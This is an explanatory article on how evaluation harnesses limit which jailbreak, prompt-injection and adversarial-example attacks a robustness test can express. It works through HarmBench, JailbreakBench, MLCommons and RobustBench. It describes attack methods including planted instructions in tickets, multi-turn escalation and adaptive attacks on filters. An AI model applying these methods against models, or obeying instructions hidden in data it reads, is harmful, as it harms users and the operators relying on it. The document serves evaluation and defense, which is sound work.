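# How evaluation interfaces limit the attacks and threat models a robustness test can express

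## What an evaluation interface fixes before any attack is run

A robustness evaluation tests how well an AI system holds up against someone trying to make it fail. Evaluators run attacks on the system and count how often they succeed, and readers usually take a low count as a sign of safety. How far they can rely on that count depends on the interface, which is the code and rules that determine what an attacker can see and send, how often they can retry, and what resources they can use. The count leaves out any attack the interface doesn't allow, even one that would have succeeded.

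### The attacks and the numbers

Research on adversarial robustness developed around image classifiers. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example as an input that someone modifies so that a trained model misclassifies it or otherwise behaves incorrectly. The classic case is a photograph that a classifier mislabels because of added noise too faint for a person to notice.

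Language models brought new kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or other data that the model reads while working for someone else. This works because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two attacks by whose intent they override, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly and calls the kind described here "indirect".

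Calling a system robust means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker it is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, where capabilities here include access, permitted actions and resources. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. In a common threat model for images, the attacker wants any wrong label, has white-box access, and may shift each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range.

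Language models have nothing that tidy. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that researchers almost always let the attacker send any text, and that "harmful" output has no formal definition. Even a plain rule such as "any input that leads to harmful content counts" would include a user typing a harmful passage and asking the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness. So people who evaluate language models have to spell out much that image researchers could take for granted.

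Results are commonly reported in one of two forms. For classifiers, the measure is robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, defines as the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. For language models, it is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases on which the attacker reaches the goal under a stated scoring rule and budget. The budget caps the queries, attempts, computation, human time or other resources the attacker uses. The name ASR is slightly misleading because, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out, the rate counts goals, not attacks. If an attacker tries fifty prompts for the same forbidden request and one works, many studies record one success out of one.

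### A harness in seven lines

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, use the word "harness" for code that wraps the calls to a model: it builds the prompt, keeps track of state and parses the output. An evaluation harness also includes the protocol around those calls and the scoring of the outcome. Here is about the simplest one that could produce an ASR:

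```python
def evaluate(target, attack, judge, goals):
    wins = 0
    for goal in goals:
        prompt = attack(goal)         # text in, text out
        reply = target(prompt)        # one call, no memory
        wins += judge(goal, reply)    # 1 if the attack worked, else 0
    return wins / len(goals)          # attack success rate
```

This looks neutral. But `attack` takes one piece of text and returns one piece of text, and that alone settles a lot.

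Conversation is out. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, the model's reply at turn *t* is *r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁), where *q*ₜ is the attacker's latest message and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the full record of earlier messages and replies. In the code above, *H* is always empty. (A turn is one exchange in a conversation that the target remembers. It differs from an attempt, which is one independent try, and from a round, which is one step of the attacker's own search, whether or not the target remembers anything.)

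`attack` also can't compute the target's gradients, because it never receives `target`. It can compute gradients on another model, but that is a poor substitute because the result may not carry over. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) describes a classifier that lost almost no accuracy to attacks transferred from another model, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

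This harness also excludes attacks on tool use. A prompt injection has to arrive in a document or a search result, but the harness accepts attacker text only in the user's message. The judge reads only the reply, so it would pass an agent that answered politely and also forwarded the user's mail to a stranger.

The code also prevents an attack from learning from its failures, because `attack` returns its prompt before the target has answered anything, and the loop then moves on. Jain and colleagues measured the effect of that kind of restriction. On three of their scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies to them won 13 of 36 battles, while an attacker that also had 15 attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones won none. Across the whole benchmark, success rates against three leading models were 0 to 1% when only the first round was scored, and 7.9 to 16.8%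 when the same battles were scored through round 15.

Researchers who model an attack as a single prompt often acknowledge the limits of doing so. Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as a mapping from one prompt to another and note that attacks on a model's weights need a different setup. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) covers only direct, black-box, single-turn attacks, on the grounds that whatever works there also works when the attacker has more freedom. This reasoning holds for attacks but not for defenses, because a model that refuses every harmful request made in a single prompt may still comply in the sixth message of a conversation.

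### Why the measured number is an upper bound

*T* is the set of attacks that the threat model permits, *H* is the set that the harness can express, meaning run without changing the attacks, and *R* is the set that the evaluators ran. *R* always lies inside *H*, but *H* may not cover all of *T*, and *R* may include attacks outside *T*.

For a test case *i* and an attack *a*, let *s*(*i*, *a*) be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A case falls as soon as one attack works on it, so:

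- true ASR = the average over cases *i* of the largest *s*(*i*, *a*) for any *a* in *T*
- measured ASR = the average over cases *i* of the largest *s*(*i*, *a*) for any *a* in *R*

Now suppose that every attack in *R* belongs to *T*. The largest value in part of a set can't exceed the largest value in the whole set. So the measured outcome on each case is at most the true one, and measured ASR, the average of these outcomes, is at most true ASR. Measured robustness is one minus measured ASR, so it is an upper bound on true robustness. The same argument applies to robust accuracy, with correct labels in place of failed attacks.

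Adding test cases doesn't remove the bias in a robustness estimate. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary testing, where the error on a held-out sample is an unbiased estimate of the general error, and a larger sample brings it closer. The error that one particular attacker causes is biased low as an estimate of the worst-case error, and only better attacks reduce that bias. Exact robustness can't be computed for networks of any useful size. Mathematical certificates, which prove that no permitted perturbation can change a label, give a lower bound on robustness, but Croce and colleagues note that this bound is often far too low. Evaluators therefore nearly always report the upper bound, which comes from attacks.

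The guarantee disappears once *R* contains attacks from outside *T*. If such an attack succeeds, it counts against the system even though the threat model excludes it, so the measured robustness can be too low. For example, Croce and colleagues report that a critic faulted DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark of image defenses, for using excessively large perturbations and for testing defenses under threat models other than the ones used to train them. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack outside the stated threat model useful research, since it may show that a defense has little practical value, but they do not count it as a break of the defense.

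The derivation also assumes that *s* is right, but in practice it comes from a judge that makes mistakes. If the judge correctly flags a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, the expected measured ASR is TPR × (true ASR) + FPR × (1 − true ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. An imperfect judge can therefore make the measured ASR higher or lower than the true ASR, even when every attack was fair.

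### Exclusion, distortion and weak search

When an evaluation overestimates robustness, it has missed a permitted attack that would have worked. The fix depends on how the evaluation missed it.

*Exclusion* means the threat model allows an attack but the harness cannot run it. *Distortion* means the harness runs the attack in a form that changes its strength or character. *Weak search* means the harness could have run a successful attack but the evaluators didn't find it.

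An invented example shows how they add up. A company tests an email assistant on 200 cases. Its threat model allows an attacker to chat with the assistant and to plant text in documents that the assistant reads. The harness is the seven-line one above. Suppose, as nobody could in real life, that we know exactly which attack would work on each case:

| Cases (invented) | The only permitted attack that works | What the evaluators did | Outcome |
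|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | a reworded prompt | found the wording | success |
| 25 | a reworded prompt | tried five wordings, all wrong | weak search |
| 35 | a conversation that reacts to each reply | pasted a scripted dialogue into one prompt | distortion |
| 40 | instructions in a document | had no way to supply a document | exclusion |
| 80 | none | ran the same prompts | truly robust |

The company reports an ASR of 10% (20 of 200 cases) and a robustness of 90%, but the true figures are 60% (120 of 200) and 40%. If the company tries thousands of wordings instead of five, it can reach at most 45 successes, or 22.5%. More computing can't raise that limit, because the other 75 vulnerable cases need a different harness. Supporting real conversations would bring the total to 80 cases, and adding a document channel would bring it to 120.

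Distortion is probably the hardest of these to spot from outside. An attack the evaluators left out is at least absent from the results table. The pasted dialogue would appear there as the conversational attack, with a success rate near zero. A reader would reasonably conclude that the assistant resists conversational attacks, when the evaluators had tested a script in which the attacker made up the assistant's replies.

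Suppose the company also runs an attack that its threat model forbids, rewriting the assistant's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the attack succeeds on 30 of the 80 robust cases and no others. With the repaired harness, the ASR becomes 150 out of 200, so measured robustness is 25% when the true figure is 40%. With the original harness, the ASR becomes 50 out of 200, so measured robustness is 75%. That is still too high, but only because the missed attacks outnumber the forbidden ones.

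Weak search has the longest record of the three. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's true risk and its risk under a particular attacker "obscurity". PixelDefend, a defense for image classifiers, kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation. Accuracy fell below 10% when Uesato and colleagues attacked it at the same perturbation size with a gradient-free search, which nudges the image in random directions and tracks how the output scores change. Such gaps often come from gradient masking, where a defense makes gradients useless for finding attacks without removing the attacks.

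### The strongest permitted attacker, who knows the defense

Most testing measures how a system does on typical inputs, which is the wrong measure when somebody picks the inputs on purpose. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker doesn't sample at random and needs to find it only once. The formulas above therefore take the largest outcome over all attacks rather than the average.

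The strongest attacker is the strongest one that the threat model permits, but how much effort it should permit is disputed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues against artificial caps on computation, because a defense whose attacks take ten seconds to find is no more robust than one whose attacks take one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise give no credit to a defense that a cluster of graphics processors could beat in a day. An operator whose likely attackers are short of money or time may reasonably measure how much of either an attack takes. Any cap should then be part of the threat model, and the robustness claim covers only attackers who stay under it. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find.

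The attacker also knows how the defense works. This assumption comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A leaked key is much easier to replace than a whole design. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and let a defender keep a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random values that the defense draws anew for each input meet both conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

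The principle also applies to black-box tests, because an attacker can know a model's design without having its weights. According to *Obfuscated Gradients*, any threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

Nasr and colleagues showed how much the assumption matters when they re-tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Many had used either a static attack set, whose inputs were fixed before anyone saw the system under test, or generic search methods run with little computation. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. They say they needed no fundamentally new attack, only careful application of existing ideas. The seven-line harness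 passes `attack` a goal but no information about the defense, so any such adaptation depends on a person studying the defense before writing the function.

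## Comparing the threat model with what the harness can run

Reading a seven-line harness is enough to see its limits, but published benchmarks have the same kinds of limits spread across their code, papers and submission rules. Evaluators can find them by writing down the threat model, listing what the harness fixes, and comparing the two line by line.

### The inventory

Evaluators should write down the threat model before anyone opens the code, because people who start with the harness tend to describe the attacker it already supports. Each line should name one thing that the attacker wants, knows or can do. It should be concrete enough to check against code, such as "can send thirty messages in one conversation" rather than "is realistic and motivated".

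The next step is to find the line of code that calls the target and work outwards from it, noting what the harness fixes:

- Access: whether the attack code receives the model itself or only a function that returns text.
- Turns: whether the target sees earlier messages.
- System prompt: who writes it, and whether the attacker can change it or write the opening words of the model's reply (prefilling).
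- Tools and inputs: whether attacker text can reach the target outside the user's message, and whether the target can do anything besides reply.
- Feedback: what the attack learns from a failed attempt.
- Budget: what stops the search, and whether anyone counts the work done before the first scored attempt.
- Scoring: what the judge reads, what counts as success, and how the harness combines several attempts at one goal.

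The evaluator then marks each line of the threat model as expressible, distorted or excluded. The inventory covers only what the harness can run, so weak search needs a separate check.

Reading the paper does not replace reading the code. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a systematization of research on prompt security, describes a test platform with a defense called `perplexity_filter`. This defense scores the target model's candidate outputs, whereas the version in the paper it cites screens incoming prompts. *SoK* discloses the difference, but someone who knew only the name would assume the wrong defense.

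The attack that a harness runs can also differ from the one it is meant to run. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a white-box attack that uses gradients to find a string which, added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. It searches over tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads, and some token sequences can't result from any typed text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox of attacks on language models, reports that earlier implementations failed to filter out some of these sequences. This and other token-handling errors weakened GCG in the older code. Fixing them raised its success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, data and algorithm.

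### Three jailbreak benchmarks

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, divide an evaluation into three stages. An attack method first receives a harmful behavior and generates test cases for it. The target model then completes each test case, always choosing the likeliest next token (greedy decoding), up to 512 tokens. Finally, a classifier decides whether the completion shows the behavior. For a behavior *y*, a target *f*, a classifier *c* and test cases *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

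ASR = (1/*n*) × the sum of *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*) over all *i*

The target *f* takes one input and returns one completion, so it can't carry on a conversation. The harness does allow a long search for a prompt, because that happens in the first stage. GCG can use the target's gradients there. PAIR can query the target repeatedly, using a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each reply. Only the finished prompt goes on to the second stage. HarmBench can therefore express an attacker who sends hundreds of separate prompts, but not one who sends six connected messages. This limit matters because people who attacked defended models over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench's behaviors, according to *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024).

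The 512-token limit matters because Mazeika and colleagues found that completion length could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under the substring-matching scores used in earlier work. They also count a completion as a success if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if it gets it wrong. This separates a model's willingness from its competence, which suits a test of refusals. A company worried about actual damage might prefer to count only answers that work.

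*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) accepts any attack method with any settings, as long as it produces one stored text string for each of 100 harmful behaviors. The submitter labels the threat model as black-box, white-box or transfer. The benchmark sends each string to the model, generates 150 tokens with greedy decoding, and has another language model judge the reply. A public leaderboard lists the success rates and links to the strings. Attackers can't change the system prompt, prefill the reply or use images. The submission rules, not the code, also bar them from using the benchmark's judge during their search.

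Stored strings have the advantage that anyone can rerun them, but strings from quite different attacks can end up under one heading. Chao and colleagues report that GCG succeeds on 80% of behaviors against Vicuna, an open-weight model, and on 4% against GPT-4. The attack on Vicuna searched for strings using the model's own gradients. GPT-4's weights weren't available, so the attack on it reused strings found on Vicuna. The 4% is a fair result for an attacker who has only transferred strings, but it is misleading for a threat model that grants access to weights. GPT-4 was still vulnerable to another attack, which combined a hand-written template with random search and succeeded on 78% of the same behaviors.

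The tests of defenses also reuse attack strings, which were found on the undefended model. A filter that blocks improbable-looking text cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 80% to 3%. JailbreakBench's code lets an attacker query the defended model, so it can run an attack adapted to the filter, but the baseline evaluation didn't include one. The evaluation therefore searched only weakly for attacks that get past the filter, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks might succeed more often.

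*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the newest of the three and has the narrowest interface. It assumes an attacker who sends one text prompt to a model with no memory and cannot see the model's weights or system prompt. The benchmark sends each of 264 harmful requests, called seeds, both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The techniques use the configurations that worked best in trials on three models.

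Some of these techniques normally query a model repeatedly until an attack succeeds. MLCommons runs that search on other models, and its rules exclude those models from the test so that no system is tested on prompts tuned against it. The paper reports that one model was nevertheless used for both. The rule is fair to the systems being compared, but it turns an attack that adapts to its target into a fixed prompt, which distorts the attack if the threat model allows retries.

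| | HarmBench (2024 paper) | JailbreakBench (2024 paper) | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | White-box, black-box or transfer | White-box, black-box or transfer | Black-box only |
| Turns | One test case, one completion | One stored string per behavior | One prompt, no memory |
| System prompt | Part of the model under test | Attacker can't change it or prefill | Attacker can't see or change it |
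| Inputs and tools | Text, with images for 110 of 510 behaviors; no tools | Text only; no tools | Text only; no tools |
| Feedback from the target | During the search | During the search | None, because the search runs on other models |
| Budget | Set by each attack | No cap; records queries | Fixed set of prompts |
| Scoring | Share of completions that attempt the behavior | Share of behaviors jailbroken | Share of responses that violate a safety standard |
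| Can express | Gradient search, repeated queries, image attacks | Gradient search, repeated queries, attacks on added defenses | Known single-prompt attacks |
| Cannot express | Conversations, planted documents, harmful actions | The same, plus prefilling and image attacks | The same, plus gradient search and any search on the target |

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are open source, and Chao and colleagues planned from the start to add new threat models to JailbreakBench. These rows may therefore be out of date, and anyone about to run either benchmark should check them against the current repository. Outsiders can't do the same for MLCommons, because it withholds its attack code and prompts from everyone except authorized auditors.

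Many of the choices in the table are common in the field. *Position* (2025), which argues that safety evaluations of language models lack robustness, lists single-turn data, English-only data and greedy decoding among the usual problems. Commercial chatbots usually sample their replies at random, so an attacker with no skill can resend a prompt that failed and sometimes succeed. Greedy decoding removes this attack because the same prompt should return the same text each time.

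### What the MLCommons figures support

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models and scored eleven attacks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for requests rewritten as jailbreaks. The difference, 7.57 percentage points, is the benchmark's headline measure, the Resilience Gap. The gap averaged about 21 points among the three smaller models, which implies an average close to zero for the five large ones. Three of the large models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

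A negative gap doesn't show that a model resists attack. The gap goes negative because it compares the plain request with an average over eleven techniques, some of them weak. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while several other categories stayed between 12% and 15%. An attacker who can send any single prompt can also send the plain request, so the best available attack can never do worse than the baseline.

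Averaging also understates what a persistent attacker could do. Suppose eleven attacks each work on a different eleventh of the requests. Their average success rate is about 9%, yet for every request there is an attack that works. MLCommons doesn't publish the share of seeds on which at least one attack succeeded, which corresponds to the true ASR defined earlier.

It is unclear why some attacks backfire. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to understand a rewritten request, that it may recognize the jailbreak and refuse, or that the judge may fail to decode the answer. Hong and colleagues found evidence that models fail to understand rewritten requests. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests, but to only 24.8% on average after black-box attacks had rewritten them. In matched cases, models answered a direct question but couldn't parse it when it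 was written as reversed text or ASCII art. This happened mostly with the small open-weight models in the study. Failure to understand is a less natural explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro than for an 8-billion-parameter model, so it may matter more there that the model recognizes the jailbreak or that the judge makes errors.

The judge is also a serious problem. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would report 37.9% unsafe responses even if every response were safe, yet the benchmark reported only 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% for jailbreaks. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark run than in the calibration, so readers cannot use the published error rates to correct the results. If it also raised more false alarms on jailbreak responses than on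 plain ones, part of the 7.57-point gap comes from the judge. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

Scoring can also exclude an attack. MLCommons implemented a twelfth attack, from a category called Content Framing and Deception, and the harness could run it. But the judge couldn't assess it properly, so the whole category is missing from the results.

Maple and colleagues selected the seeds based on how models had already responded to them. They kept only harmful requests to which at least two of twelve models had given an unsafe answer, then favored those that most of the models had handled safely. This gives the attacks some safe behavior to break, but it leaves out requests that nearly every model refuses when asked plainly, and a jailbreak might matter most on those requests.

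The results show only that, on requests other models had sometimes answered, known single-prompt jailbreaks drew more flagged responses from these eight models than plain requests did. Nearly all of the net increase came from the three smaller models. The 18.65% figure doesn't estimate how often a determined user would succeed, and it excludes attacks that take more than one turn. The paper's executive summary describes a resilient system as one that seldom produces violating content "even in response to emerging jailbreaks", but a test of known techniques can't establish resistance to emerging ones.

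### Toolkits with wider interfaces

Some toolkits restrict attacks much less. In *AdversariaLLM*, an attack receives the model, its tokenizer and the dataset, and runs its own loop. This is enough for GCG and also for Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that uses the target's replies to escalate towards forbidden content. The toolbox also supports attacks on embeddings (the numbers into which a model converts its input), which nobody could carry out through a chat window. It measures queries, time and computation, and counts those used to find a prompt separately from those used to sample answers to it.

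Unlike JailbreakBench, it doesn't directly support defenses added around a model, such as SmoothLLM, which queries the model with several randomly altered copies of a prompt. It also focuses on open-weight models. JailbreakBench would therefore be a better choice for a company that wanted to test a hosted model behind a filter, despite the single stored string.

General toolkits such as PyRIT and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, are harder to place in a table like the one above because the evaluator chooses the target, attack and scoring. Two evaluations built with the same toolkit can have very different limits, so a report that names only the toolkit doesn't give enough information to identify them.

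Hong and colleagues classify 272 studies, covering conversations, changes to a model's weights and much else, but their platform runs only single-turn attacks. It has 16 black-box attacks and 4 that need white-box access. The six hosted models faced only the 16, while the five open-weight models faced all 20. GCG needs white-box access, so its missing results for hosted models mean that it wasn't run, not that it failed. Hong and colleagues compare the two groups only on the attacks they share. They also run a multi-turn method called ResponseAttack as a single prompt with a fixed prefix, and they label this change clearly. This version had one of the lowest success rates on the hosted models, but that is weak evidence about the original attack.

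### The case for a narrow scope

MLCommons deliberately left out conversations and planted instructions. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain why in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, which laid the groundwork for v1.0. Their best reason is that a narrow test shows what failed. If a benchmark mixes jailbreak prompts with poisoned training data and tool exploits, a failure could come from the model or from how somebody configured the system around it, and a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know which.

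A buyer mostly needs to know whether the product fails. A wider benchmark could test for that and still allow narrow comparisons by reporting each kind of attack separately. Comparisons made within a narrow scope may also not hold outside it. Conley and Chang (2026), of Cisco, tested 15 proprietary models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the models ranked differently on the two kinds of test. If that holds up, the model with the best single-prompt score may not be the one that best withstands multi-turn attacks. Cisco sells security products and has some interest in this result, but the result is not surprising.

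Reproducibility is a weaker reason to prefer single-prompt tests than it seems. An evaluator can store a conversation as easily as a prompt, and *AdversariaLLM* logs every token sent to the model. Conversations do branch, though, and Maple and colleagues are right that an attacker who adapts makes controlled comparison harder. Single-prompt tests also have reproducibility problems, because completion length and token handling affect their results. MLCommons's two benchmark releases both used single prompts, and their average gaps were 19.8 and 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues caution against reading the drop as progress, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed.

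Evaluators may reasonably want to limit costs, but excluding multi-message conversations saves little money. Chao and colleagues found that GCG used an average of 256,000 queries per behavior on Vicuna, while PAIR used 34. Mazeika and colleagues put GCG at 20 minutes per test case on one high-end graphics processor, or about 133 hours for HarmBench's 400 text behaviors. A six-message conversation takes almost no computation by comparison. An evaluator with a small budget should cap the computation without restricting how an attack uses it.

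MLCommons also has good reasons for keeping its attacks secret, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train against the test. These reasons justify limiting what it publishes, but they don't limit what it can run, since it could keep a whole conversation secret as safely as a single prompt. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from rerunning the benchmark or checking whether it implements each attack at full strength.

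*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* argues that single-prompt attacks stay usable in looser settings, but those settings often give the defender more tools too. The GCG strings that broke Vicuna 80% of the time were still usable with a filter added, but they worked 3% of the time. A single-prompt failure is therefore good evidence that the bare model is vulnerable, but weaker evidence that a product built on it is.

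A narrow scope makes sense for comparing models on one well-defined weakness, but much less sense for deciding whether a product is safe to release, because its users won't stay within that scope.

### A support chatbot with memory and account tools

A hypothetical online shop has a chatbot that answers customers, remembers their earlier conversations, reads support tickets, and can change delivery addresses and issue refunds. The shop built it on an open-weight model that was graded "Very Good" in the MLCommons benchmark. Grades below the top one are relative to a reference model, and "Very Good" means that the model's rate of violating responses under attack was at most half the reference model's. The shop wants to cite the grade as evidence that the chatbot is secure.

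| Line of the shop's threat model | MLCommons v1.0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker wants harmful text that would embarrass the shop | Scores text in eleven hazard categories | Covered for those categories |
| The attacker wants a refund or another customer's parcel | Scores text, not account changes | Excluded |
| The attacker types in the chat window and has no access to weights | Same access | Covered |
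| The attacker can send thirty messages in a conversation | One message | Excluded |
| The attacker can plant a false "fact" today and use it next week | No memory | Excluded |
| The attacker can hide instructions in a support ticket | Attacker text arrives only in the prompt | Excluded |
| The attacker sees each refusal and can rephrase and try again | Prompts fixed in advance | Distorted |
| The shop's own system prompt and filters are in place | The published grade belongs to the model without them | Different system |

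The grade is relevant to only one attacker, a customer who tries to get something vile out of the bot with a single message copied from the internet. Even for that attacker, it describes the underlying model rather than the shop's chatbot. MLCommons's method can in principle test a whole system through its text interface, so the shop could have the chatbot itself assessed with its filters on, but this would fix only the last row.

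The shop should worry most about the refund row. An attacker might get a refund through a polite, harmless-looking exchange, so the evaluator has to check the account as well as the text. Testing the support-ticket row requires an environment where the chatbot reads documents and calls tools, such as the one in the agent benchmark AgentDojo.

For each row the harness doesn't cover, the shop can extend the harness, change the product or admit the gap. Changing the product sometimes takes the least work. If the chatbot forgets everything when a conversation ends, the shop can drop the attack through memory from the threat model. If a human approves every refund, the refund row stays, but the attacker now has to fool an employee too. Wherever the shop cites the grade, it should also list the rows it can neither test nor design away.

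## Deciding what a benchmark admits: the case of RobustBench

The online shop in the last example had a product and needed a harness that could test it. The maintainers of RobustBench instead chose a harness they trusted and excluded the classifiers it couldn't test reliably. Their rules, reasons and results are public, so RobustBench is a good case for studying the benefits and drawbacks of that choice.

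### The threat model

RobustBench's best-known leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "deer". An attacker with white-box access wants any wrong label and may add to the image any perturbation δ from the set

Δₚ = {δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}

where ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the limit. RobustBench measures size in two ways. In the maximum norm (*p* = ∞), the size is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the limit is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Euclidean norm (*p* = 2), it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the limit is 0.5. Croce and colleagues took such limits from earlier research, which had chosen them so that a permitted perturbation shouldn't change what the picture shows.

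Neither of these sets contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean size 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. A change of 0.5 to a single number is within the Euclidean limit but is almost sixteen times the maximum-norm limit. RobustBench ranks models separately under each norm.

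RobustBench also has leaderboards for other image datasets and for common corruptions such as fog and blur. The corruption leaderboards involve no attacker. They report average accuracy on already degraded images, which is different from robust accuracy.

### AutoAttack

Nobody can try every perturbation in such a set, so the benchmark depends on an attack that searches the set well. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They designed it to run without tuning because they had found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could evaluate their defenses badly. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, passing each one only the images on which the earlier ones failed.

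The first two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular white-box attack on images. PGD starts from the image and repeats one step:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₖ + η∇*L*(*x*ₖ))

*L* is a loss, a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. Each step follows the gradient ∇*L*, and η sets how far to move. If the step goes too far, *P* brings the result back to the nearest permitted image. Ordinary PGD keeps η fixed, and a bad choice of η can make a weak classifier look strong.

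Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step size η as it runs. It starts with a step of 2ε. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. This lets it explore widely at first and then search closely around promising images. AutoAttack gives each run 100 steps.

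The first APGD attack uses the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*ᵧ, where *p*ᵧ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. When *p*ᵧ is almost exactly 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. A developer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the classifier's scores by a large constant, which doesn't change its decisions.

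The second APGD attack replaces that loss with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the scores *z* that the classifier gives each class before it converts them into probabilities:

DLR = −(*z*ᵧ − largest other *z*) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎)

The loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the constant cancels. AutoAttack uses a version that targets nine wrong classes in turn. On one defense from 2020, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD with this loss reduced it to zero.

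The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves towards it, and repeats. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) designed it for an attacker who sees only the classifier's output probabilities. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image in AutoAttack.

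Croce and Hein ran all four attacks on 49 published models without random components. AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for every model but one, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. For the one exception, the original figure was 0.03 points lower and came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts. Each of the four attacks did badly on at least one model. Cross-entropy APGD fell short of the best attack on the same model by as much as 89 points, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59. APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable, with a worst shortfall of just under 12 points.

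### The three admission rules

Some defenses beat only a fixed set of attacks. An evaluator can expose them by adapting the attack to each defense, as Nasr and colleagues did, but this takes time and makes results hard to compare. Croce and colleagues instead restrict which classifiers can enter RobustBench.

First, a classifier must have gradients that are generally not zero. This excludes thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of on/off digits showing which thresholds the value exceeds. A tiny change to a pixel usually crosses no threshold, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero, which makes three of AutoAttack's four attacks useless. An attacker can often get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense but computes gradients through a smooth substitute. BPDA is hard to standardize because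 someone has to choose a suitable substitute for each defense. Croce and colleagues add that they knew of no competitively robust defense based solely on zero gradients.

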